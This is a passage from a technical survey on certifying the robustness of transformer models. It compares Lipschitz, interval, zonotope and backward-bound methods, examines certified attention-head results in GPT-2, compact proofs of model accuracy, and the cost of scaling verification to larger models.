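Much of that looseness comes from reducing each layer to one number before combining the layers, which discards signs and directions. Bounding the norm of the whole network's Jacobian, which is the product of the layers' Jacobians, keeps both. For example, 24 copies of the block x − 0.9x have a combined Jacobian of 10⁻²⁴, but bounding the two terms in each block separately gives a constant of 1.9 per block and a product of about 4.9 million.

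The slopes of a nonlinear network vary across the perturbation set, so a certified bound on the whole Jacobian must cover every value that each slope can take. Combining those ranges brings back the dependency problem. The Jacobian of one block is also large, with about 23 billion entries for 196 tokens of width 768. A program can compute its norm at a single input without storing the whole matrix, but this is not enough when the entries vary over a region.

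The small network from the first section computes y = h₁ − h₂, and each input may change by up to ε from the point where y = 3. In the ℓ∞ norm, the Lipschitz constants are 3 for the first layer, 1 for ReLU and 2 for the final subtraction. Their product is 6, so y can fall by at most 6ε. The Jacobian calculation in the first section used the range of each neuron and gave a tighter bound of 4ε.

| Method | Lower limit on y | Certified radius |
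|---|---|---|
| Product of constants | 3 − 6ε | 0.5 |
| Intervals | 3 − 5ε | 0.6 |
| Whole Jacobian | 3 − 4ε | 0.75 |
| Backward linear bounds | 3 − 4ε | 0.75 |
| True minimum | 3 − 3ε | 1 |

The last two methods give the same bound here, but they prove different things. The Jacobian bound limits the change in y between any two inputs in the set. Backward linear bounds place y between two linear functions of the input, and y could still rise and fall steeply between them. These linear bounds are enough to prove that a prediction stays the same, but they don't directly give a Lipschitz constant.

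*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis* compares LoFAST with α,β-CROWN, a general verifier built on backward linear bounds, on small vision transformers with 128 numbers per token. The models were trained with limits on the Lipschitz constants of their layers. They replace layer normalization with a step that shortens long vectors, leaves the rest unchanged, and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The table gives certified rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for ℓ2 perturbations. A dash means that α,β-CROWN failed, in some cases because its numbers overflowed.

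| Layers | Method | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2% | 14.1% | – | 6.7 |
| 3 | LoFAST | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 0.055 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9% | – | – | 13.3 |
| 4 | LoFAST | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7% | – | – | 20.4 |
| 5 | LoFAST | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.094 |

At the smallest radius, backward bounds certify considerably more images than LoFAST, and their advantage grows with depth. LoFAST is more than 100 times as fast, but its losses of precision compound from layer to layer. At ε = 0.1, adding two layers reduces the share of images it certifies from 3% to zero.

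LoFAST and α,β-CROWN complement each other. On a three-layer model at ε = 0.05, α,β-CROWN alone certified 14.35% of the images. Running LoFAST first, and α,β-CROWN only on the remaining images, raised this to 20.03% and cut the average time per image from 6.06 to 4.17 seconds. At ε = 0.02, the combination certified the same 41.99% as α,β-CROWN alone and cut the average time from 4.33 to 1.71 seconds.

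These rates depend heavily on the restricted weights and the replacement for layer normalization. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* finds that, with the older bound of Hu and colleagues, local Lipschitz constants give no useful certificates on CIFAR-10.

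## What has been certified about trained language models?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the individual parts of a trained model do. A researcher might conclude that one attention head detects repeated names. The evidence usually comes from running the model on examples, so the conclusion may not hold for other inputs. Since 2024, several groups have tried to replace such evidence with guarantees, but the sets of inputs covered differ greatly, and some results called certificates cover only the inputs that were tested.

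### Three properties of an attention head

Zhang and colleagues certify how a head distributes its attention when the vectors of all the tokens vary at once, each coordinate by up to ε. They consider three properties of the attention weights aⱼ at one position:

- The token that receives the most attention stays the same.
- Certain chosen tokens together always receive at least a given share of the attention, such as 20%.
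- The entropy, −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ, stays within a given range. Entropy measures how spread out the attention is: it is 0 if one token receives everything and log K if K tokens share equally.

The method certifies the first property by comparing the scores directly and showing that no other token's score can reach the top token's. The other two properties need certified ranges for the weights, combined with the simplex constraint. Suppose three weights each lie between 0.2 and 0.5, as in the earlier softmax example. The first two tokens then receive at least half the attention, because the third weight is at most 0.5. The entropy is lowest, at 1.03, when the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and highest, at 1.10, when they are equal.

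The printed proof of the lower limit on entropy fills up the weights greedily, as in the linear case, but doesn't give the order, and the wrong order can give a false limit. For example, suppose the first weight lies between 0 and 0.5, the second lies between 0.3 and 0.45, and the third equals 0.35. Starting with the token that has the highest upper limit gives weights of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, with an entropy of 1.10. But weights of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35 are also possible, and their entropy is 1.05, so 1.10 is not a valid lower limit.

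### Duplicate-token heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads, with layers and heads numbered from 0. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) had classified heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in layer 0, as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated token to its earlier copy. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences that each repeat a name, and tested whether the second copy's most-attended token stays the same under every perturbation in the set.

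| Head | Attends to the duplicate, unperturbed | Certified, ε = 0.0005 | Certified, ε = 0.001 | Certified, ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59 of 60 | 58% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 31 of 60 | 47% | 7% | 0% |

Heads 0.10 and 0.5 behave almost identically on the original sentences, but at ε = 0.001 their certified rates are 95% and 3%. They are a better example of a difference that single-input inspection misses than heads 0.10 and 0.1. The paper describes the difference of 98 percentage points between those two as invisible to such inspection, which is an overstatement because their unperturbed counts of 60 and 36 already separate them.

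A low certified rate could also come from loose bounds, and the paper gives no attack results for these 60 sentences. On five other texts, with all the heads in Layer 0 and ε = 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases and 72.7% survived an attack. Loose bounds therefore lowered the certified rate only slightly on average, and head 0.1 probably does change its target under small perturbations.

Certifying a circuit (several heads that work together) requires every head to pass for the same sentence. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 both passed for only one of the 60 sentences at radius ε = 0.0005. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 both passed for all 60 at radii up to 0.001, and for 54 at 0.002.

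Results for the three properties can also differ within the same head. On 30 prompts whose first and last tokens are the same, head 0.10 kept its most-attended token in 73% of prompts at ε = 0.002. It passed the check for attention on the chosen token in every prompt and the entropy check in none.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using certificates to decide which head to remove from a toy model with two heads and 1,218 parameters. The task requires attention that varies with the input, so they removed the head with the more stable attention. The usual method is to remove the head with the smaller gradient. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% with certificates and 78.5% with gradients. But in the run they examined most closely, an ordinary attack on the attention weights identified the same head, so choosing a head may not require a proof.

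### Deeper layers and the next token

The next table shows how often each method certified the most-attended token. The last column gives the share of cases that survived an attack, which no sound method can exceed.

| Model | Layer | ε | Polynomial zonotopes | Intervals | CROWN | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |
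| GPT-2 small | 2 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 90.9% |
| BERT-tiny | 1 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 3.8% | 51.2% | 95.0% |

From Layer 0 to Layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the certified rate falls by 22 points while the share that survives the attack rises by 5 points. The fall therefore probably reflects looser bounds rather than less stable attention. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the Jacobian zonotope describing Layer 1's input, which keeps only 128 of 6,144 columns. The Layer 2 figures come from a single text.

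They also test whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same after all 12 layers. Computing the Jacobian for all 50,257 logits would take too much computation, so they do it only for the 20 leading candidates. Every other token's logit can change by at most the length of its embedding times the distance the final vector moves. They certified the top token for 98% of 50 texts at ε = 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002, while it stayed the same under attack for 100%, 96% and 90%. They attribute the drop to 40% to the crude limit for the other tokens, and estimate that comparing only the 20 candidates would certify 90%.

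All these radii are small. For BERT-tiny, they are 3–7% of the smallest gap between tokens, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word with another. The paper measures these gaps only for BERT-tiny, so the corresponding percentage for GPT-2 is unknown.

One experiment does use sets that contain several real sentences. For each group of five paraphrases of equal length, Zhang and colleagues built a zonotope that contains all five and the points between them. Its spread is up to 3,500 times that of the usual ball. In BERT-tiny's first layer, they certified the most-attended token in 43–57% of cases for one head and 0–57% for the other, depending on the group of paraphrases. On the usual ball, they certified almost all cases for both heads, so the difference between the heads appeared only on the larger sets.

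### Are the deeper certificates proofs?

The certificates for the most-attended token in BERT-tiny's first layer are proofs, because the score polynomials are exact there. In GPT-2, normalization adds an error term, which the method tightens with the shrinking rule. As shown earlier, this rule can introduce a false dependency, but it applies only when a computed range exceeds the normalization limit, which is unlikely at such small radii.

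From the second layer on, the certificates rely on the Jacobian zonotope, whose remainder depends on how much the network's slope changes across the perturbation set. Zhang and colleagues compute the slope at 30 points in the set, take the largest change and multiply it by a safety factor. The largest change among 30 points is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and the proof needs an upper bound. Multiplying by the safety factor gives one only if the factor is large enough, and they don't prove that it is. For eight GPT-2 tokens, the set has 6,144 dimensions and 2⁶¹⁴⁴ corners, so 30 points could easily miss the region where the slope changes most.

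The next-token result relies on a second sampled quantity, the distance the final vector moves, which is estimated from 20 perturbations. Earlier drafts multiplied this estimate by 1.5, and two of the resulting certificates proved false when an attack changed the predicted token. Raising the factor to 2 removed both false certificates and lowered the certified rate at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

Their first defence is that a closed-form limit based on Lipschitz constants always exists and is larger than the sampled estimate. But a larger valid limit doesn't make the estimate valid. The certificates use the estimate, and they would probably fail with the closed-form limit. For the input to the last layer of their four-layer toy model, at ε = 0.005, the estimate is 0.061 and the closed-form limit is about 125. That model normalizes vectors of eight numbers. If the learned scale is 1, no normalized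 number can exceed √7, or about 2.6, so a remainder of 125 adds nothing to what normalization already guarantees.

The closed-form limit also needs checking. For each block, it uses a Lipschitz constant between 9 and 26, which the paper describes as global. But with the usual stabilizer, a single normalization can have a slope of about 316 times its learned scale. Unless the learned scales are very small, constants this low require a proved lower limit on the standard deviation throughout the perturbation set.

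The other defence is that attacks found no counterexample in 450 cases (150 texts at three radii each), but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. All the cases test the model's output rather than its attention. They also include the cases that led to the higher safety factor, so they aren't an independent test of it.

Some of the paper's attention results contradict its claim of soundness. For attention on chosen tokens in GPT-2's first layer, the method certified 95.4% of cases at ε = 0.001, but only 89.0% survived the attack. At ε = 0.005, it certified 85.4%, but only 44.8% survived. If both percentages refer to the same 480 cases and the same threshold, at least 40% of the cases at the larger radius have a false certificate. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack disrupted attention in cases their method had certified, which a sound method rules out. The certified entropy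 ranges are also narrower on average than the ranges the attack found. In the last layer of the toy model at ε = 0.005, the method certified the most-attended token in 85% of cases, but only 80% survived the attack.

The GPT-2 results for the most-attended token never exceed the attack limit. The figures for heads 0.1 and 0.10 concern this property and come from Layer 0, so they are more reliable than the results for the other properties or deeper layers.

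### How understanding a model shortens a proof

A different approach covers every possible token input to a model, rather than nearby vectors. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head and 32 numbers per token, with no feed-forward layer or normalization. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. Each proof gives a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

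Running a model on every input proves its exact accuracy. Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the model works. In these models, a token's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each unit of its value, almost regardless of which token is attending. The number 41 therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. The head then copies the tokens it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

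The first shortcut uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. A mixture of different smaller numbers is never harder for the model than the worst case in which they are all the same. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the final one and one other. If the model is right on all of these that are relevant to a given sequence, it is right on that sequence too. This proof certifies an accuracy of 95.3% and takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input.

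Still shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by bounding parts of the model separately, but this brings back the dependency problem. Suppose a score is the sum of f = −y and g = y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. Minimizing the two parts separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, which uses y = 10 in f and y = 0 in g. The true minimum is 0. Gross and colleagues first average g over z, which gives y + 0.5, and move this average into f. The parts are now 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their separate minima add up to 0, the true minimum. On the real models, this step doubles the certified accuracy.

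| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Parts bounded separately, with averaging | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Parts bounded separately, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues measure how much of a model's behaviour a proof leaves unexplained. They count the numbers still needed to describe that behaviour once we accept the proof's assumptions. A proof that checks every input makes no assumptions, so it leaves 2³⁰ numbers, one for each of the 64 logits on each input. The three-number proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs leave about 2¹³.

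A proof must allow for the worst case in anything it leaves unexplained. The matrix that determines the query–key scores has one dominant component, about 600 times as large as the next. Keeping that component and bounding the rest still certifies 67.5%. But the matrix is a product of several others, and a proof that simplifies each of those separately must allow for all the leftover errors reinforcing one another. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof certifies almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network.

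The bounds also depend on how accurate the explanation is. Proofs that approximated a model's score matrix with a single component could certify higher accuracy when the matrix was closer to having only one.

The method scales well to longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the three-number proof takes about 2²⁹ and certifies 88.4%. Scaling to larger models is harder because someone first has to explain how they work. Gross and colleagues leave feed-forward layers and normalization to future work.

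### Proving that a prompt makes a model ignore added text

In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) also prove statements about real tokens. Their input is a fixed string, followed by free text up to a given length and a fixed final token. They call a model "overwhelmed" by the fixed string if it predicts the same next token whatever the free text is.

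The proof compares the worst-case deviation, W, with the gap between the two highest logits on one permitted input. W is the most that any logit can differ between two permitted inputs, and we can find the gap by running the model once. On any other permitted input, the leading token's logit can be lower by at most W and any other token's can be higher by at most W. If W is less than half the gap, the same token therefore has the highest logit on every permitted input. For example, with a gap of 3 and a W of 1.2, the leading token stays at least 0.6 ahead.

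To bound W, Stambler and colleagues limit the share of attention that the free text can receive. If F is the smallest possible sum of exp(score) over the fixed tokens, and T is the largest possible sum over the free tokens, that share is at most

T / (F + T)

With 500 fixed tokens, 20 free tokens and equal scores, the free tokens get 3.8% of the attention weight. If each free token's score could be higher by 2, their share could rise to 23%. The free text affects attention by taking weight from the fixed tokens and by contributing its own values, and the proof bounds both effects. A longer fixed string usually reduces both.

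The theorem covers any free text, but the experiments prove only a narrower claim, in which the free text is any reordering of a given passage. The model has one layer, represents each token with 512 numbers, and was trained on news articles. One passage is a quotation from *Hamlet* with more than 10²⁰ possible orderings, too many to test. The fixed strings had up to 500 tokens and consisted of random characters, news sentences or the repeated phrase "what is it". The limit on W fell sharply at about 180 tokens and again at about 350, and some of the longer strings provably fixed the model's prediction.

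Stambler and colleagues then let the model continue writing and added each new token to the fixed string. For the *Hamlet* passage, the guarantee still held with the repeated phrase and the random characters. With the news sentences, or with a longer passage from Hemingway, it failed after a few tokens.

Two of the printed formulas need correction. The normalization formula computes the mean and variance of each coordinate across tokens, but layer normalization computes them within each token's vector. The bound on the fixed tokens' contribution leaves out the value matrix. If the code follows these formulas, the reported cases should be rechecked. Stambler and colleagues say that Lipschitz constants could extend the method to deeper models, but the bounds would be too loose to be useful.

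### When the set contains only the tested inputs

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for blocks of much larger models, including TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The method copies a block's weights into a separate program, runs the original and the copy on some prompts, and records the differences. The TinyLlama tests used four short prompts (90 tokens in total) and a harder set of ten prompts (251 tokens). A block passes if at least 94% of the tokens have an error of at most 0.01 and if tokens with almost unchanged loss account for at least 90% of the total loss.

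These certificates cover only the tested prompts, and even there up to 6% of the tokens can exceed the error tolerance, as Andric clearly states. Others can use the certificates to verify that the files are unchanged and to reproduce the measurements, but the certificates guarantee nothing about new prompts.

Andric also proves a general theorem with Lean 4, a program that checks proofs. If each copied block i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every input, and both versions have a Lipschitz constant of at most Lᵢ, then the complete models differ by at most

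Σᵢ εᵢ · (product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j)

The theorem is valid for all inputs, but its assumptions are not proved for TinyLlama, where each εᵢ is only the largest error on the tested prompts. Even if these values held for all inputs, the bound would be too large to be useful. For five of the 22 blocks, the estimated Lipschitz constants lie between 160,000 and 600,000. If every later block had the smallest of these constants, the bound would allow the first block's error of 0.002 to grow to more than 10¹⁰⁶, while the largest difference in the tests was 2.13.

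Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses an automated solver to prove properties of circuits over a stated list of prompts. The main example is a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof covers 1,280 prompts and shows that:

- the circuit always makes the same choice as a simple reference program;
- changes that are irrelevant to the task don't affect the choice;
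- removing any of the circuit's three connections changes the choice on at least one prompt;
- the choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final residual stream vector.

For the first three properties, the verifier checks each prompt in the set individually, so the guarantee covers the whole set but no untested inputs. Somani acknowledges this limit and reports that the solver found a counterexample outside the set.

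The last property holds for infinitely many vectors. If u and v are the unembedding rows of the two quotation marks, the choice is safe up to a radius of

lead of the correct mark / ‖u − v‖₁

The smallest such radius over the 1,280 prompts is 0.01515. This formula is exact because only a linear step follows the perturbation. The perturbation enters after all the attention and feed-forward layers, so the certificate does not cover how those layers respond to a change in the prompt.

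The circuit also isn't part of an ordinary GPT-2. Somani started from a model with sparsemax attention and a piecewise linear activation function, then removed its layer normalization and replaced the circuit's attention with a short program that selects tokens by identity and position. Attempts to find a small exact circuit in the trained model had failed. For a similar task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

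## What does a certificate cost, and how large a model can it cover?

Certifying attention patterns in the second layer of GPT-2 medium takes about 45 minutes for an eight-token text, while running the whole model on that text takes a fraction of a second. The gap between these times depends mainly on how much information the certification method keeps about each activation.

### Cost in forward passes

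A forward pass is one ordinary run of the model. Suppose a transformer has L blocks, n tokens and d numbers per token, with 4d neurons in each feed-forward layer. A block has about 12d² weights, 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward layer, and uses them at every position. The scores and weighted averages take another 2n²d multiplications, so the block costs about

12nd² + 2n²d

The first term dominates for texts shorter than 6d tokens, and the estimates below use only that term unless they concern the scores themselves.

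Interval bounds need a centre and a half-width for each activation, so computing them takes about as much computation as two forward passes, however many words vary. Forward linear bounds bound each activation below and above by linear functions of the p input coordinates that vary. Updating the coefficients of these functions at every layer takes about as much computation as 2p forward passes, where p is d if one word varies and nd if every word does.

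Backward propagation from a single output costs only about one forward pass once the verifier knows the range of every activation. Getting those ranges is the expensive part. In the comparison by Xie and Alanwar, the standard version of CROWN runs a separate backward calculation for every intermediate quantity. A quantity in block k has to go back through k blocks. With at least 4nd ranges per block, one for each feed-forward neuron, the lower limits alone cost about

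4nd · (1 + 2 + … + L) ≈ 2ndL²

block passes, or 2ndL forward passes. A variant called CROWN-IBP takes the intermediate ranges from intervals and runs one backward calculation at the end. This is far cheaper, but every relaxation then depends on loose ranges.

| Method, with every word varying | Cost in forward passes | Growth of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | Lnd² |
| Backward bounds, ranges from intervals | about 3 | Lnd² |
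| Forward linear bounds | 2nd | Ln²d³ |
| Backward bounds for every range | at least 2ndL | L²n²d³ |

Doubling the depth therefore doubles the computation needed for forward bounds but quadruples it for full backward bounds. Huang and colleagues give the complexity of their backward method as N² for a network of N neurons. That matches the number of coefficients, but computing each one takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the layer width.

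Shi and colleagues' combined method avoids most of this growth. Their estimate of m²n coefficient matrices is probably too high, because the backward part stops at the nearest attention layer, a fixed number of steps away. The true growth should be closer to mn.

Tuning the relaxations multiplies the running time again, because each gradient step repeats the calculation. In tests by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, the tuned version of CROWN took 9 to 22 times as long as the plain one.

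### The price of a noise symbol

A zonotope with h symbols stores h + 1 numbers per activation, so its affine steps take about as much compute as h + 1 forward passes. But ReLUs add symbols, and multiplying two activations exactly multiplies their symbol counts. If each activation has 128 symbols, their product has 16,384 terms, and multiplying two such products gives 268 million.

Constraints can help limit the number of error symbols. Zhang and colleagues counted the separate symbols in their two-layer toy encoder, with four tokens of eight numbers each. There were 80 by the end of the first block. In the next attention step, the plain polynomial zonotope had 120, while the version with the simplex constraint had 8.

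If order reduction caps the number of symbols at r, their method costs on the order of

L · (n²dr² + n·d·f·r)

where f is the number of feed-forward neurons per token. The first term comes from the scores: n² pairs of tokens, d coordinates and r² pairs of symbols. The paper puts the overhead compared with intervals at r²/d, which is about 21 for r = 128 and d = 768. But this assumes that intervals cost Ln²d², and computing the scores with intervals takes only about n²d operations per block. For that step the overhead is r², or about 16,000.

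Zonotopes with product rules that need less computation can still be faster than backward bounds. Huang and colleagues describe DeepT as much more efficient than backward propagation but no tighter, which is hard to reconcile with the 28-fold gain in radius that Bonaert and colleagues reported.

### Memory for one BERT-sized layer

BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, represents each token with 768 numbers. Each of its layers has 12 attention heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons per token. For a text of 128 tokens, one feed-forward layer has 128 × 3,072 = 393,216 hidden activations. The table shows the memory needed to bound them all, at four bytes per number.

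| Method | Numbers per activation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 3.1 MB |
| Zonotope with 128 symbols | 129 | 0.2 GB |
| Forward linear bounds, one word varies | 1,538 | 2.4 GB |
| Forward linear bounds, all words vary | 196,610 | 309 GB |

Backward bounds also need 309 GB of memory once they cross an attention layer, even if only one input word varies, because each neuron then depends on the vectors at all 128 positions, and each vector has 768 coordinates. Processing 1,000 neurons at a time reduces the memory to 0.8 GB. The program then has to run 394 batches through all the earlier blocks, though the total arithmetic stays the same.

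Exact products also take a lot of memory here. The layer has 12 × 128² = 196,608 attention scores, and with 128 symbols, each score can have 16,384 quadratic terms. Storing them all takes 12.9 GB, or about half that after merging eᵢeⱼ with eⱼeᵢ.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses two standard ways of spreading large models over several processors to make more memory available for verification. The number of coefficients still grows with the square of the text length.

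### Why exact answers are out of reach in general

Finding the exact minimum of a ReLU network's output is NP-hard because a method that did it quickly for every network could also quickly solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every formula.

To see the connection, write 1 for true and 0 for false. ReLUs can then compute logic:

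NOT a = 1 − a

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. To rule these out, the construction subtracts a penalty a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each input a. The penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula's value never exceeds 1, so the final output reaches 1 only if some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. Deciding whether the output always stays below 1 therefore decides whether the formula is unsatisfiable.

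This concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier. But k ReLUs that can each be on or off may divide the perturbation set into up to 2ᵏ pieces, with a different linear function on each.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound black-box method, which only queries the model, may have to try every permitted string, since any untested string could be the one that fails. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ texts of four tokens.

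Some relaxations lie between linear bounds and exact answers. A semidefinite relaxation has a variable for the product of every pair of quantities, so it can capture many dependencies that linear bounds miss. For the BERT-sized feed-forward layer, the matrix of products would have 491,521 rows and take almost 1,000 GB to store. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep only selected pairs. They also run faster relaxations first and use the slower ones only for wrong labels not yet ruled out. On a small digit classifier without attention, this certified as many images as the semidefinite method alone and cut the average time by up to 86%.

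### What exact methods have solved

Liao and colleagues simplified a lane-departure transformer so that an optimizer could compute its exact radius. The transformer has one layer, two heads and about 1,600 neurons. It reads ten time steps of 14 measurements, and only the last step varies. Even so, the optimization problem has about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

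Most of those binary variables come from sorting the scores, which is the first step of sparsemax. The encoding needs a 10 × 10 grid of them for each position in each head, or 2,000 in all. By the same count, a BERT-sized layer with 128 tokens would need about 25 million.

The plain encoding took 2,367 seconds on average over five inputs. Liao and colleagues reduced this to 223 seconds by computing tighter intervals for sparsemax and by searching for counterexamples in thin shells, starting with the shell closest to the original input. Some of the plain runs stopped at a time limit of about an hour, so the real speed-up is probably larger than the ratio of these averages.

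Branch and bound can handle ordinary softmax. It splits the problem into parts, bounds each one, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared it with their own incomplete method in two small settings, where each problem had one attention block, four tokens and 16 or 32 numbers per token. Branch and bound left 25 of the 48 problems undecided and stopped with an error on 4. The incomplete method proved more of the 48 problems and took about 0.04 seconds each.

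Branch and bound took an average of 268 seconds on the narrower blocks and 395 on the wider ones. If the undecided problems all ran to the ten-minute limit, they account for 250 and 375 seconds of those averages. A longer limit would probably raise both the averages and the number of problems solved.

Zhang and colleagues give an exact method for the most-attended token in the first layer when only the token doing the attending varies. The worst case then lies at a corner of the perturbation box, so the method checks all 2ᵈ corners, where d is the model's width. They consider this feasible up to d = 16 (65,536 corners), but GPT-2 has a width of 768, which gives about 10²³¹ corners.

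Sometimes a better algorithm avoids the exponential running time. For the softmax step, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi checked every corner in 0.11 seconds with 16 tokens. The time roughly doubles with each added token, so 32 tokens would take about two hours and 48 tokens about 15 years. Their sorting procedure took 0.0004 seconds for 16 tokens and 0.005 seconds for 128.

However, this hardly changes the time needed for a complete certificate. On a full block with a feed-forward layer, their verifier took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN. Of the 1.13 seconds, sorting took an estimated 0.0002 seconds, while bounding the scores, the values and the later layers took about 90%.

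### Reported times

A dash means that the paper doesn't give the hardware alongside the times.

| Source | Model | Hardware | Question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Text classifiers, 64 numbers per token | TITAN X GPU | Certified radius for one word | 12–15 s forward, 24–27 s combined, 140–181 s backward |
| Huang and colleagues | Text classifiers, 3 layers, 256 numbers per token | – | Same prediction at a fixed radius? | Up to 21 s with fixed planes, up to 100 s with tuned planes |
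| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | One attention block, 4 tokens | RTX 5090 GPU | Positive lead at a fixed radius? | 0.03–0.04 s Vertex-CROWN, 1.5–1.8 s tuned CROWN, 268–395 s branch and bound |
| Liao and colleagues | One layer with sparsemax, 1,600 neurons | Intel i9 CPU, 18 threads | Exact radius | 2,367 s plain, 223 s improved |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-tiny, Layer 1 | – | Same most-attended token? | 0.7 s |
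| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Layer 0 | – | Same most-attended token? | About 5 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Layer 1 | – | Same most-attended token? | About 22 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, all 12 layers | – | Same next token among 20 candidates? | About 18 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, Layer 1 | – | Same most-attended token? | About 2,700 s |

The times can be usefully compared only within a row or among the rows for GPT-2 small. Finding a radius takes several queries, about 15 in the tests by Huang and colleagues, so at 100 seconds per query, one radius could take 25 minutes. The TITAN X is also roughly a decade older than the RTX 5090.

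The perturbation sets also differ. Shi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues vary one word, while Zhang and colleagues vary every token. Some of the models omit the division in normalization. The GPT-2 results beyond Layer 0 rely on a sampled error estimate, so those times are for bounds that are not fully proven.

### The largest transformer so far

As of late 2026, the largest transformer with published certificates for a whole neighbourhood of inputs appears to be GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. The certificates involve only a small part of the model. The most-attended token in Layer 1 depends on the first block and on the second block's query and key matrices. Together these have about 15 million weights, or 4% of the model. In Layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the query and key matrices have 1.2 million weights, about 1% of that model's 124 million.

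The next-token test uses all 12 blocks of GPT-2 small, but it also relies on sampling. Output certificates that avoid sampling have covered only smaller pre-trained models, such as the four-layer TinyBERT that Liu and colleagues tested. Huang and colleagues didn't try larger pre-trained models, citing the limits of current techniques and of their GPUs.

The time needed to certify the next larger model is hard to predict. GPT-2 medium is only a third wider than GPT-2 small. With the same number of tokens and symbols, the time for Layer 1 should less than double according to the formula from Zhang and colleagues, but it rose from 22 to 2,700 seconds. They attribute this to wider generators, but the extra width explains only a small part of the 120-fold increase.

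Models in use are much larger than GPT-2 medium. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, one of the models in the BlockCert tests, is about eight times its size. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 1,900 times as many as GPT-2 medium. Text length may be a greater obstacle than model size. The Layer 1 tests on GPT-2 use eight tokens, and a prompt of 8,000 tokens has a million times as many pairs of positions.

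A large parameter count doesn't by itself rule out every kind of certificate. A product of Lipschitz constants needs only one norm per weight matrix, and the result applies to every input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a paper on LipNeXt, a method for scaling Lipschitz-based certification to billion-parameter models. But for an ordinary transformer, such a product is easy to compute but too large to be useful, like the 10⁷⁰ calculated earlier for twelve attention blocks. Lipschitz-based methods usually get useful constants by restricting the model's design or training.

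## Can a model be trained so that its bounds are tight?

Two networks can compute the same function and have very different bounds. Suppose a layer computes ax + bx with trainable weights a and b, and the correct output is 0.1x. An ordinary training loss depends only on a + b, so weights of 1 and −0.9 do as well as weights of 0.05 and 0.05. But for x between −1 and 1, the interval bound has half-width |a| + |b|, which is 1.9 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. If the loss also includes the interval bound, training moves towards the weights with the tight bound.

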